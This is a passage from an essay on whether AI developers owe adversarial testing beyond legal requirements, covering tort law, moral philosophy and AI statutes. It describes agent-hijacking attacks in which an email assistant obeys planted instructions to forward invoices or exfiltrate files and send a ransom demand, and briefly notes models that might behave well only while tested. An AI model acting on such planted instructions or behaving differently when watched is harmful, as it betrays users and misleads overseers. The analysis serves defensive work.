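# Whether AI developers have an ethical duty to test their systems against all foreseeable attacks when no law requires it

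## The question, its terms and one example

Before releasing a system to the public, developers of artificial intelligence often attack it as an opponent would, a practice called adversarial evaluation or red teaming. An attack is any deliberate attempt to make a system do harm or fail, whether by its user or by an outsider who reaches it through its inputs, its training data or the stored model. Most developers have no legal obligation to do such testing, and where the law does require it, it seldom specifies how much is enough. The ethical question is whether developers have a duty to test anyway, to whom they owe it, and how much testing it requires.

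One example is a firm about to release an assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages in the user's name. The firm is the developer because it trained the underlying language model. A company that built the same product on someone else's model would be a deployer. No law requires the firm to test the assistant against attacks.

The most familiar attack starts with an ordinary-looking email from a stranger. A line in the email instructs any AI assistant that reads it to forward last week's invoices to an outside address. The assistant does so because the model receives the developer's instructions and the contents of the mailbox as one stretch of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking and traces it to an old weakness in computer security, the lack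 of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

A rarer attack uses the same route and does far more damage. In one of CAISI's test scenarios, the hijacked agent emails the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to a stranger, deletes the originals and the sent message, and then sends the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that mass data theft succeeded much less often than simpler hijacks, but argued that developers should still take it seriously because of the harm to the victim. The model tested dates from October 2024, so the success rates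 are out of date, but the point about severity still holds. For the firm's assistant, the target would be years of private correspondence instead of a cloud drive.

In the last attack, many senders write harmless messages over several months. None of the messages contains an instruction, but together they lead the assistant to misjudge whom its user trusts, and it eventually passes a confidential letter to the wrong person. Suppose that nobody has ever carried out or demonstrated this attack, but that one of the firm's engineers once raised the possibility in a meeting.

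### How an adversarial evaluation runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how one large developer tests its systems. Before testing starts, the developer draws up a threat model, which lists who might attack, what they would want and how they could get at the system. For the email assistant, the list would include fraudsters who can write to the user, a former partner who still has the user's password, and the user, who may want to send spam. The developer then uses the list to choose testers. A firm worried about fraud needs people who know how fraud works, just as OpenAI brought in scientists to see what its o1 models could do with biological experiment protocols.

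The testers then try to draw out the model's fullest performance instead of accepting its first answer. They may use a version without safeguards. A safeguard is any measure for preventing people from doing harm with a system, such as a trained refusal or a filter on incoming mail. Afterwards, they attack the version with the safeguards in place. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between testing early and testing late. An early version reveals the model's raw abilities but behaves differently from the product. Testing the finished product shows the behavior users will get, but people may already be using it by then.

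*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards by working through the four possible combinations of results. If the model can do little damage even without safeguards, and the safeguards work, release is probably safe. If it can do little damage but the safeguards fail, release may still be acceptable, though the developer should fix them before building a more capable model. A dangerous model with working safeguards may be released under restrictions, provided that the company protects the stored model from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. A dangerous model whose safeguards fail should not be released. The paper focuses on weapons and large-scale cybercrime, but the scheme also applies to an assistant that can send mail. Such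 an assistant is dangerous without safeguards almost by construction, because if it acts on every instruction, it will act on an attacker's. This firm's decision therefore depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work.

For each finding, testers record the input, the output, the kind of harm, its severity and the reason for that rating. The developer fixes what it decides to fix, the team tests again, and somebody eventually has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Good findings can become permanent tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used its GPT-4 model to produce many more prompts like the testers' own, then checked automatically that the system refused or reworded the forbidden ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that outside parties gather or check the evidence, and that developers reassess their safeguards regularly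 after release, because people keep finding new ways around them. In separate work, it also proposes that developers use the results to model how far the safeguards would deter real misuse.

In practice, red teaming often happens late. Eleven people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, said it came after the software was complete, when any finding means expensive rework.

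Testing, repairing and releasing are separate acts, and a duty to do one does not imply a duty to do the others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) holds that organisations need not address every risk their testers find, although they benefit greatly from knowing about it. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* treats evaluation as a way to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. So the firm might discover the ransom attack, judge it too rare to fix, release the assistant and still have fulfilled its duty to evaluate, even if it had done wrong in other ways. It might also remove the danger without any testing, by taking away the assistant's ability to send. The duty to evaluate depends on other duties, because developers would have no obligation to look for dangers if nobody ever had to act on the findings.

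### The question word by word

Does an AI developer have an affirmative duty to test its systems against all foreseeable attacks when no law requires it? Nearly every key term in this question can be read in a strong or a weak sense, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes only interpreting the terms differently.

An "affirmative" duty is a duty to do something rather than to refrain from doing something. A duty to test is affirmative, but Abraham and Kendrick (2019) argue in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* that very little follows from the label. Their opening case is a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car. American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, requires the driver to take reasonable care to avoid the collision but requires nothing of a bystander on the corner who sees it coming. The driver must press the brake, which is as positive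 a step as shouting a warning. This undermines the usual explanation, that the driver acts while the bystander merely fails to act. Abraham and Kendrick also discuss the landlord who must consider whether poor security will expose tenants to robbery. Lawyers call this duty affirmative, although the landlord, like the driver, is anticipating a risk and taking precautions against other people's choices. In the strong sense, calling a developer's duty to test "affirmative" means that the developer is like the bystander and is being asked for a special service to strangers. The word can also be used in a weaker sense, for the active part of the ordinary care that anyone owes while doing something risky. The landlord is the closer parallel for an AI developer because in both cases the immediate harm comes from a criminal.

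"Evaluate" can mean a full campaign of repeated testing, with outside experts, on versions of a system with and without safeguards, or it can mean running a published list of known attacks once. The difference matters because CAISI found that a model that resisted older hijacking attacks well was much more vulnerable to new ones that testers had designed specifically for it.

"All" might mean every individual attack, down to each wording of the hijacking email, or only every kind of attack, with a fair sample of each. No developer can test every individual attack on a system that accepts ordinary language. Anyone who takes "all" to mean all the attacks worth testing for holds a different view, because they no longer require testing against every foreseeable attack.

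A foreseeable attack is one that a competent developer could anticipate before release, whether or not this developer did. This definition prevents a firm from excusing itself by not looking, but it doesn't specify how detailed the anticipation must be. The ordinary hijack is foreseeable on any reading, and so is the ransom attack, which a government body has publicly described. The slow campaign of harmless messages is foreseeable only if imagining an attack in outline is enough. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an online torts textbook, gives the modern legal default as a duty to refrain from conduct that foreseeably harms others, but someone must still decide how far ahead a developer has to look.

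In its weak sense, "in the absence of legal requirement" means that no statute orders the test. Its strong sense adds that no court would hold the developer liable for skipping it, which is much rarer. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, argues that red teaming remains the industry's standard of care even though the US government has rescinded the executive order that endorsed it. If so, a victim of the email hijack might sue for negligence, which is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, even without a testing statute. The paper bases its claim on official guidance and leading companies' voluntary promises, which are weak support for holding a small firm to the same standard.

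No firm could fulfil the duty if every word of it were read in its strongest sense. The weakest reading requires only that developers run the known attacks once before launch, and few people would object to that. The serious disagreement is over the readings in between.

### A duty to help, or part of the duty not to harm

Moral philosophers distinguish positive duties, to help people, from negative duties, not to harm them. Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes that people have duties not to harm others, while the existence of duties to render aid is controversial. Negative duties also seem to weigh more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn both defend this view by arguing that it takes more to justify interfering with a person than to justify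 withholding help. Quinn adds that if others were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would not be yours in any serious sense. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some set of rights needs priority, not why it should be the negative ones. The debate continues, but most critics of particular theories still share the intuition that negative duties weigh more.

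Testing could count as a form of help or as part of the duty not to harm that binds anyone who releases a product. If it is help, the firm would be spending its own money to protect people from criminals, and it could reply that plenty of others need help more. If it is part of the duty not to harm, the firm need not rescue anybody, but it must avoid putting into people's mailboxes an assistant that strangers can turn against them. After the release, a thief no longer has to fool the user and can instead write a sentence that the assistant will act on.

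Tort law includes the same idea. Abraham and Kendrick quote the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a person ordinarily owes reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". The duty can arise without any earlier fault. For example, a driver whose car stalls in the road must take care to protect oncoming traffic, even if they did nothing to cause the stall. The legal rule does not transfer directly, since the email assistant threatens money and privacy more than physical safety, but the moral idea that whoever introduces a danger has to attend to it applies to any kind of loss.

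One difficulty is that someone else does the harm. Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence, keeping it going, removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and failing to stop it. She counted the last two as merely allowing harm. The attacker starts the theft. The developer has arguably removed a barrier, because the user's own judgement used to stand between a stranger's instruction and the sending. On Foot's view, that is still allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat such enabling as a separate category. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

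Another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is relevant to a firm's duties after release. Someone poisons a teapot in the morning, and in the afternoon she can either warn the person who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must give the warning, although saving five would normally come before saving one, because her earlier act makes failing to prevent this death worse than failing to help. The poisoner meant to kill and the firm does not, so the case better supports the claim that releasing a system strengthens the firm's duty to prevent harm from it than any claim about how much. Fiona Woollard has also argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

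Even with that uncertainty, the negative reading is easier to defend. It starts from a duty that everyone accepts. It assigns the testing to whoever releases the system, whereas a general duty of aid would fall on anyone with the skill to test. A firm that cannot afford to test can also meet the duty by not releasing the system. But the negative reading cannot establish how much testing is enough, because a duty not to harm does not require removing every risk. For example, drivers must brake for pedestrians but need not stay at home to avoid any chance of hitting one.

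### Duty and praiseworthy extra effort

Philosophers call good acts that go beyond duty supererogatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern discussion of such acts to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Urmson's example is throwing oneself on a grenade to save others, which is admirable but not wrong to omit. Much thorough testing might be supererogatory too, on a more modest scale. If the firm spends six months and hires outside specialists to explore the attack that exists only as an idea, it may deserve praise, and a competitor that did less may deserve no blame. But if the firm skips testing for the ordinary hijack and a user's invoices go to a thief, that user has standing to complain, which is the practical difference between a duty and extra effort.

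A duty can also leave room for choice without becoming optional. Kant called such duties imperfect. Charity is the standard example, since people must be charitable but may choose whom to help and when. The encyclopedia distinguishes imperfect duties from supererogation, because they bind as firmly as any other duty and differ only in how much they leave to the person's judgement. A developer might likewise be bound to take adversarial evaluation seriously and be free to choose its testers, methods and order of work, but not to do nothing.

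### Three answers

The first answer, the full duty, is that developers are ethically obliged to test their systems against all foreseeable attacks, even when no law requires it, because they choose to release the systems and other people bear the consequences.

The reasonable-care duty requires developers to do as much evaluation as the size of the risk justifies, and no more. A likely or ruinous attack requires substantial evaluation, while one that is both unlikely and minor may require none.

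The remaining view is that developers owe nothing beyond what the law requires, or that the responsibility belongs to someone else, such as the attacker, the deployer or the state.

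## What the law requires, and how a legal duty differs from an ethical one

Whether developers can meet their responsibilities just by obeying the law depends on what the law covers. As of early December 2026, the general AI statutes of the European Union and the American states cover a few large companies, and most of these laws regulate what the companies publish more than how they test their systems.

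The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because Article 55 requires some developers to attack their own models. Three American states have passed laws of a different kind, which apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and New York's RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.

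| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | How much testing is enough | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Adversarial testing and a record of it | Whatever reflects the "state of the art" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | Testing before sale, and resilience against attack | Enough to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement |
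| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | A published plan and summaries of results | No standard | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No standard | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | No standard for testing | January 2028 for the plan and the audit |

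### The European duty to test

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties for models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025. A systemic risk arises from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread through the many products that use it, seriously affecting areas such as public health or security. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and the evaluation must include adversarial testing.

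The Act leaves the details to other documents. A developer can follow an approved code of practice or a European technical standard. If it does neither, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying. This is closer to a standard for how much is enough than anything in the American laws, though what counts as adequate changes as the field develops. A developer that relies on last year's list of attacks may no longer meet the standard, given CAISI's finding that attacks designed for a particular model succeed where older ones fail.

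Article 55 probably doesn't cover the firm with the email assistant unless the firm trained an exceptionally large model. Even then, the firm would have to look for systemic risks, and the theft of one customer's invoices isn't one. A general vulnerability to hijacking might be a systemic risk if thousands of products inherited it from the same model.

Articles 9 and 15, which are more specific about attacks, apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 9 requires the developer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves, including by tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. For the systems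 they cover, the two articles come fairly close to the full duty, although they require protection "appropriate" to the risk and don't mention every foreseeable attack. An email assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses. The duties are not yet in force, because an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

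### State laws on plans, reports and audits

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three American laws use the same core regulatory template. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Frontier developers with lower revenues need only publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact them.

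None of this requires anyone to run a particular test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

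The laws have some force because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. In New York, failing to do so is a violation, for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. A company that promises outside red teaming before every major release must therefore carry it out, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to promise little. The published summaries partly offset this incentive, because customers, journalists and rivals can see when a company has done less than its competitors.

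Illinois goes further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reporting to verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and its main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and to assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor can therefore find that a company skipped tests it had promised, but the act gives the auditor no standard for judging whether the company promised enough tests.

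All three laws also cover only "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, or committing crimes such as extortion without meaningful human oversight. The ransom attack on the email assistant resembles the second kind, but it would have to hit a vast number of mailboxes in one incident to cause a billion dollars of damage.

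Legislators in California and New York thought developers should do more than publish plans. Both laws open with a finding that collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers "taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A legislative finding creates no enforceable obligation, but this one is good evidence that the legislators expected more from developers than the statutes require, and its wording is close to the reasonable-care duty. The California Legislature also found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. It exempted those companies to avoid burdening them, not because it had concluded that they have nothing to test for.

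### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override the state laws (pre-emption), but Congress had passed no statute to do this by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts of the previous year as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force can only bring lawsuits, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

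Congress may change what the law requires of AI developers. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers that month but that the shape of federal AI policy remains unclear.

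People who disagree about pre-emption often agree that AI needs more oversight. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate in which the head of an industry association argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, while a Utah legislator objected that three years without new state rules is "a lifetime in AI". Either outcome would make little difference to the email firm. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations. The Act also preserves generally applicable law, which would ordinarily include negligence law.

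A statutory duty can disappear quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Developers whose only reason to test was the statute would have lost that reason when the governor signed the replacement, even though the systems and the people exposed to them had not changed.

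### What negligence law adds

A developer that no testing statute covers can still be sued. New York's act expressly preserves duties under other laws, and Illinois's bill has a similar clause. The most important of these other laws is negligence, under which a court judges the developer's care after harm has occurred, often by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented.

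A developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors skip the same test. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges when they ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The crews would have heard storm warnings on working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device. The case concerned a ship's fitness for sea, but courts have long applied its reasoning to negligence. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but the court makes the final decision.

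A developer also cannot always plead ignorance. Clarence Borel, the worker in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), developed fatal lung disease after installing asbestos insulation for more than thirty years. A federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, including what reasonable tests would have revealed, and added that "the extent of research and experiment must be commensurate with the dangers involved." In the email assistant example, the firm could hardly defend itself by claiming not to know about the ordinary hijack, since a brief test would have exposed it.

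In *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), a case about silicone breast implants, a California appeals court refused to treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. It held that the duty to test is part of the duties to design a product carefully and to warn people about its dangers. If nobody ran a test, nobody knows what it would have shown, so a claimant cannot trace an injury to the missing test alone. This ruling may protect AI developers less than implant makers. No one can go back and run a ten-year study of a patient, but an expert witness may be able to send the hijacking email to a stored copy of the model and show the court what happens.

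Even so, the customer whose invoices went to a thief would have a difficult case. American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the firm's terms of service may limit its liability further. The customer would also have to show that testing would have led the firm to change the design or give a warning, and that the change or warning would have prevented the theft.

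Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot service after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true, as courts do so early in a lawsuit, and the parties agreed to settle in early 2026 without a trial. The case supports the view that ordinary tort law can apply to the design of an AI product, but it involved no attacker and doesn't settle how much testing a developer owes.

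In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive will matter more than negligence for some victims. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. If a third party contributes to the damage, for example by exploiting a security weakness, that does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, but not merely because they failed to look for it.

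The directive covers only certain losses to individuals: death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for professional purposes. If the ransom attack permanently destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim. The directive would not cover the theft of business invoices.

### Who is left uncovered

Most AI developers still have no statutory duty to attack their own systems. Companies whose models fall below the thresholds have no such duty unless their product is high-risk under the EU Act or is in a field with its own rules, such as medical devices. Frontier developers that earn less than $500 million a year have only light reporting duties in the American states. The frontier laws mostly don't cover deployers either, even though the deployer is often the one who connects a model to a mailbox or a bank account. New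 York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

The gap will narrow somewhat in December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to start requiring regular security testing of much of the software on the European market. This could include an email assistant sold as an app. Many users outside Europe will still lack a comparable law, and the Act does not specify how many attacks a developer must try.

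Even a large developer can comply fully with all three state laws while doing nothing about attacks that rob people one at a time, because such attacks never reach the scale of a catastrophe. The ethical question matters most in practice for these attacks, since fraud against individuals is much more common than disaster.

### Two firms that skip the same test

Suppose two firms sell nearly identical email assistants. Both plan a week of hijacking tests but cancel them to meet their launch dates. Within a month, thieves attack the first firm's assistant and steal a customer's invoices, while nobody ever attacks the second firm's.

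Only the first firm could lose a negligence case, because a claimant has to prove damage. The second firm's customers have no loss to sue over and will probably never hear about the cancelled tests. But both firms made the same decision, with the same information and for the same reason, so if developers have an ethical duty to test before release, both broke it when they cancelled the tests.

Some people will still think that the first firm did something worse. Thomas Nagel discussed this reaction in "Moral Luck" (1979), using the example of a truck driver who neglects to have his brakes checked and then runs over a child. Most people would blame him more than an equally careless driver who met no child, although only luck separates them. Philosophers disagree about whether this reaction is justified. It may come partly from the first firm's additional duties to tell the customer and try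 to make good the loss. Both sides can accept that the second firm also did something wrong.

The law can also make a firm liable when it has done nothing wrong, because strict liability assigns the cost of an accident regardless of blame. A third firm might test as much as the risk seems to justify but miss a weakness that a far more expensive test would have found. Under the EU directive, it might have to compensate a user whose personal files an attacker destroyed, even though a defender of the reasonable-care duty would say the firm had done all it should.

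Legal and ethical duties also begin at different points. The state laws apply once a developer crosses a threshold of computing power or revenue, which officials can check, but the danger doesn't rise suddenly at that threshold. An ethical duty would begin when a firm exposes people to a risk by releasing a system, and it would become more demanding as the risk grew. The two duties also require different things. A company could satisfy California's disclosure rules with an honest account of weak testing, whereas an ethical duty to test would require a serious effort to find out what attackers could do.

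Legal and ethical duties also differ in who can hold a developer to account. The New York act and the Illinois bill give individuals no right to sue for violations, and the attorney general brings the case. Negligence law lets people sue if they have suffered certain kinds of loss. Ethically, the email firm has to answer to everyone it puts at risk, including people who are not its customers. For example, an attack could expose a confidential letter sent to a user of the assistant, even though the sender agreed to no terms of service and may not know that the assistant exists.

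A claimant in court has to prove that the firm was probably careless, and the best evidence is usually inside the firm. A firm that secretly breaches an ethical duty has still breached it, although outsiders can't fairly blame it until they have evidence. If a firm breaches a legal duty, a court can order damages and the state can impose a fine, although a $1 million fine is just 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. When the duty is ethical, other people can criticise the firm, refuse to buy from it or resign from it, but they cannot force it to test.

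Legal duties also depend on jurisdiction. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A hijacked assistant can do the same damage to a user in a country with no AI law as to one in New York, and it would be hard to explain why the developer owed the first user less care.

A legal duty has some advantages over an ethical one. Developers can read a statute in advance, and it applies equally to their competitors. If the rule is clear enough, they can also know when they have done enough. Nobody certifies that a firm has fulfilled an ethical duty, and a firm judging itself may be too lenient. These are good reasons to want better laws, but they don't justify ignoring a known danger until legislators address it.

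### Ethics after compliance

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes hard ethics, which people use when they argue about what the law should be, from soft ethics, which concerns what they ought to do "over and above the existing regulation". Soft ethics applies once an organisation has complied with the law.

It follows that soft ethics can never recommend breaking the law. Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi adds that, in soft ethics, "ought" also implies "may". The email firm might learn a lot by attacking its customers' real mailboxes without telling them, but privacy law would generally forbid this, so the firm should build realistic test accounts instead.

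Soft ethics fits a company covered by Article 55 well. Such a company must already test for systemic risks, and the further ethical question is whether it should also test for thefts from individual users. Floridi thinks the approach works best where existing law is reasonably good, and he has European data protection law in mind. The email firm has very little law on testing to go beyond. People who conclude that the firm must test will often also conclude that the law should require it, which is an argument in hard ethics. Soft ethics also doesn't determine how much testing is owed, since someone who accepts it could hold either the full duty or the reasonable-care duty.

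Companies can misuse their voluntary efforts by presenting them as a reason to avoid regulation. Floridi criticised this practice as "ethics lobbying" in a 2019 paper on the risks of unethical behaviour in digital ethics. A developer can deserve credit for testing beyond what the law requires and still be wrong to oppose a law that would make its competitors test too.

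## The view that developers owe thorough testing whatever the law says

The full duty would apply even where no law requires testing, so its defenders must justify it on other grounds. They can argue that a release puts other people at risk, that developers are responsible for what they fail to find out, or that developers are best able to test. They can also appeal to standards that professional and international bodies have already published. These arguments reinforce one another, but they don't all justify the same amount of testing.

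### Imposing a risk without consent

When the email firm releases its assistant, it exposes its users, and everyone who writes to them, to the risk that an attacker will read their emails, and most of these people never agreed to that risk. Defenders of the full duty hold that anyone who exposes others to a risk without their consent must justify it, and that the justification depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be. A firm that has never attacked its own assistant has little idea how easily an attacker would succeed. On this view, it therefore cannot justify the release and must test first, whatever the law requires.

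The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defended the claim about justification in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. He thought other considerations override this right when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. The assistant's users may also gain more than they risk. But someone who sends a user a confidential letter shares the risk and gets almost nothing in return, so the firm would struggle to meet Hansson's condition in her case.

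The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies similar reasoning to the largest AI companies. He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

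Häggström notes three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, whereas the passenger knows the odds of a crash. The possible gains and losses are also vastly greater with AI. The driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He thinks that all three differences strengthen the company's obligation to hold back.

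The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than he suggests, since a very useful product could justify more risk than a slightly shorter taxi ride. He also assumes that advanced AI could kill everyone and puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, though he admits others can contest that estimate. The email firm's risks don't threaten humanity's survival, but like Altman, the firm doesn't know how large its risks are, and it hasn't asked the people who write to its users whether they accept them.

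Asking everyone would be impractical. Häggström cites a 2006 paper in which Hansson asked whether informed consent, the rule that doctors need a patient's agreement before treatment, could extend to large engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, hardly any such project could go ahead. Hansson argued that without a veto the arrangement should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. The email firm can warn its users, although it can't tell them much about a risk it hasn't examined. It has no practical way to ask everyone who corresponds with those users, so it needs a justification for exposing the correspondents to the risk that doesn't depend on their consent.

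Critics can object that every activity imposes some risk on others. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in their 2012 survey of the philosophical literature on imposing risks. If people had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive a car or light a gas stove in a block of flats. Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid this problem, but it could let a firm put a few people in grave danger because many others gain a little. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He would not mind if the taxi driver tried a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street. A developer might claim that its product's risks are also too small to matter.

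Defenders of the full duty can reply that a developer who claims the risk is small needs evidence. Drivers can point to decades of accident records, but the developer of a new assistant has none. Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

How convincing the demonstration must be depends on how much harm an error would do. Silk (2024), in *A New Kind of Risk?*, applies to AI what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the principle that researchers should demand more evidence for a conclusion when a mistake would do more harm. If a test for hazardous chemicals were right only 80% of the time, for example, most people would want further evidence before relying on it. The email firm would likewise need stronger evidence that nobody can use its assistant to steal a whole mailbox, which could be ruinous for the victims,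 than that the assistant can't send spam, which would be a nuisance. The principle answers the objection about everyday risks, but it makes the amount of testing depend on the seriousness of the attack.

Small risks can also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development if its chance of causing human extinction were below 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the next model and every competitor's model would then be allowed the same risk. If each release independently carried a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The same arithmetic applies to lesser harms. If each of the email firm's monthly updates has a 1% chance of enabling a mass theft, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about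 11%. A firm that considered each update separately might never notice the total risk it was imposing.

A developer can sometimes justify a risk it has not measured. Adversarial testing can show that an attack works, but not how many criminals will try it, so it never measures the whole risk. A firm can also design some risks away without testing for them. But the developer does need good reason to believe that the risk is acceptably low. It will rarely have such a reason for a product that reads strangers' messages and can act on them unless someone has tried to attack the product.

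Häggström himself wants the largest companies to stop rather than test more. He thinks their present methods cannot show that a very capable model is safe, partly because the model might behave well only while people are testing it. For those models, his reasoning supports the view that developers should not release what they cannot test. It gives better support to a duty to test ordinary products, whose risks testers can examine more easily.

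### The shipowner's excuse

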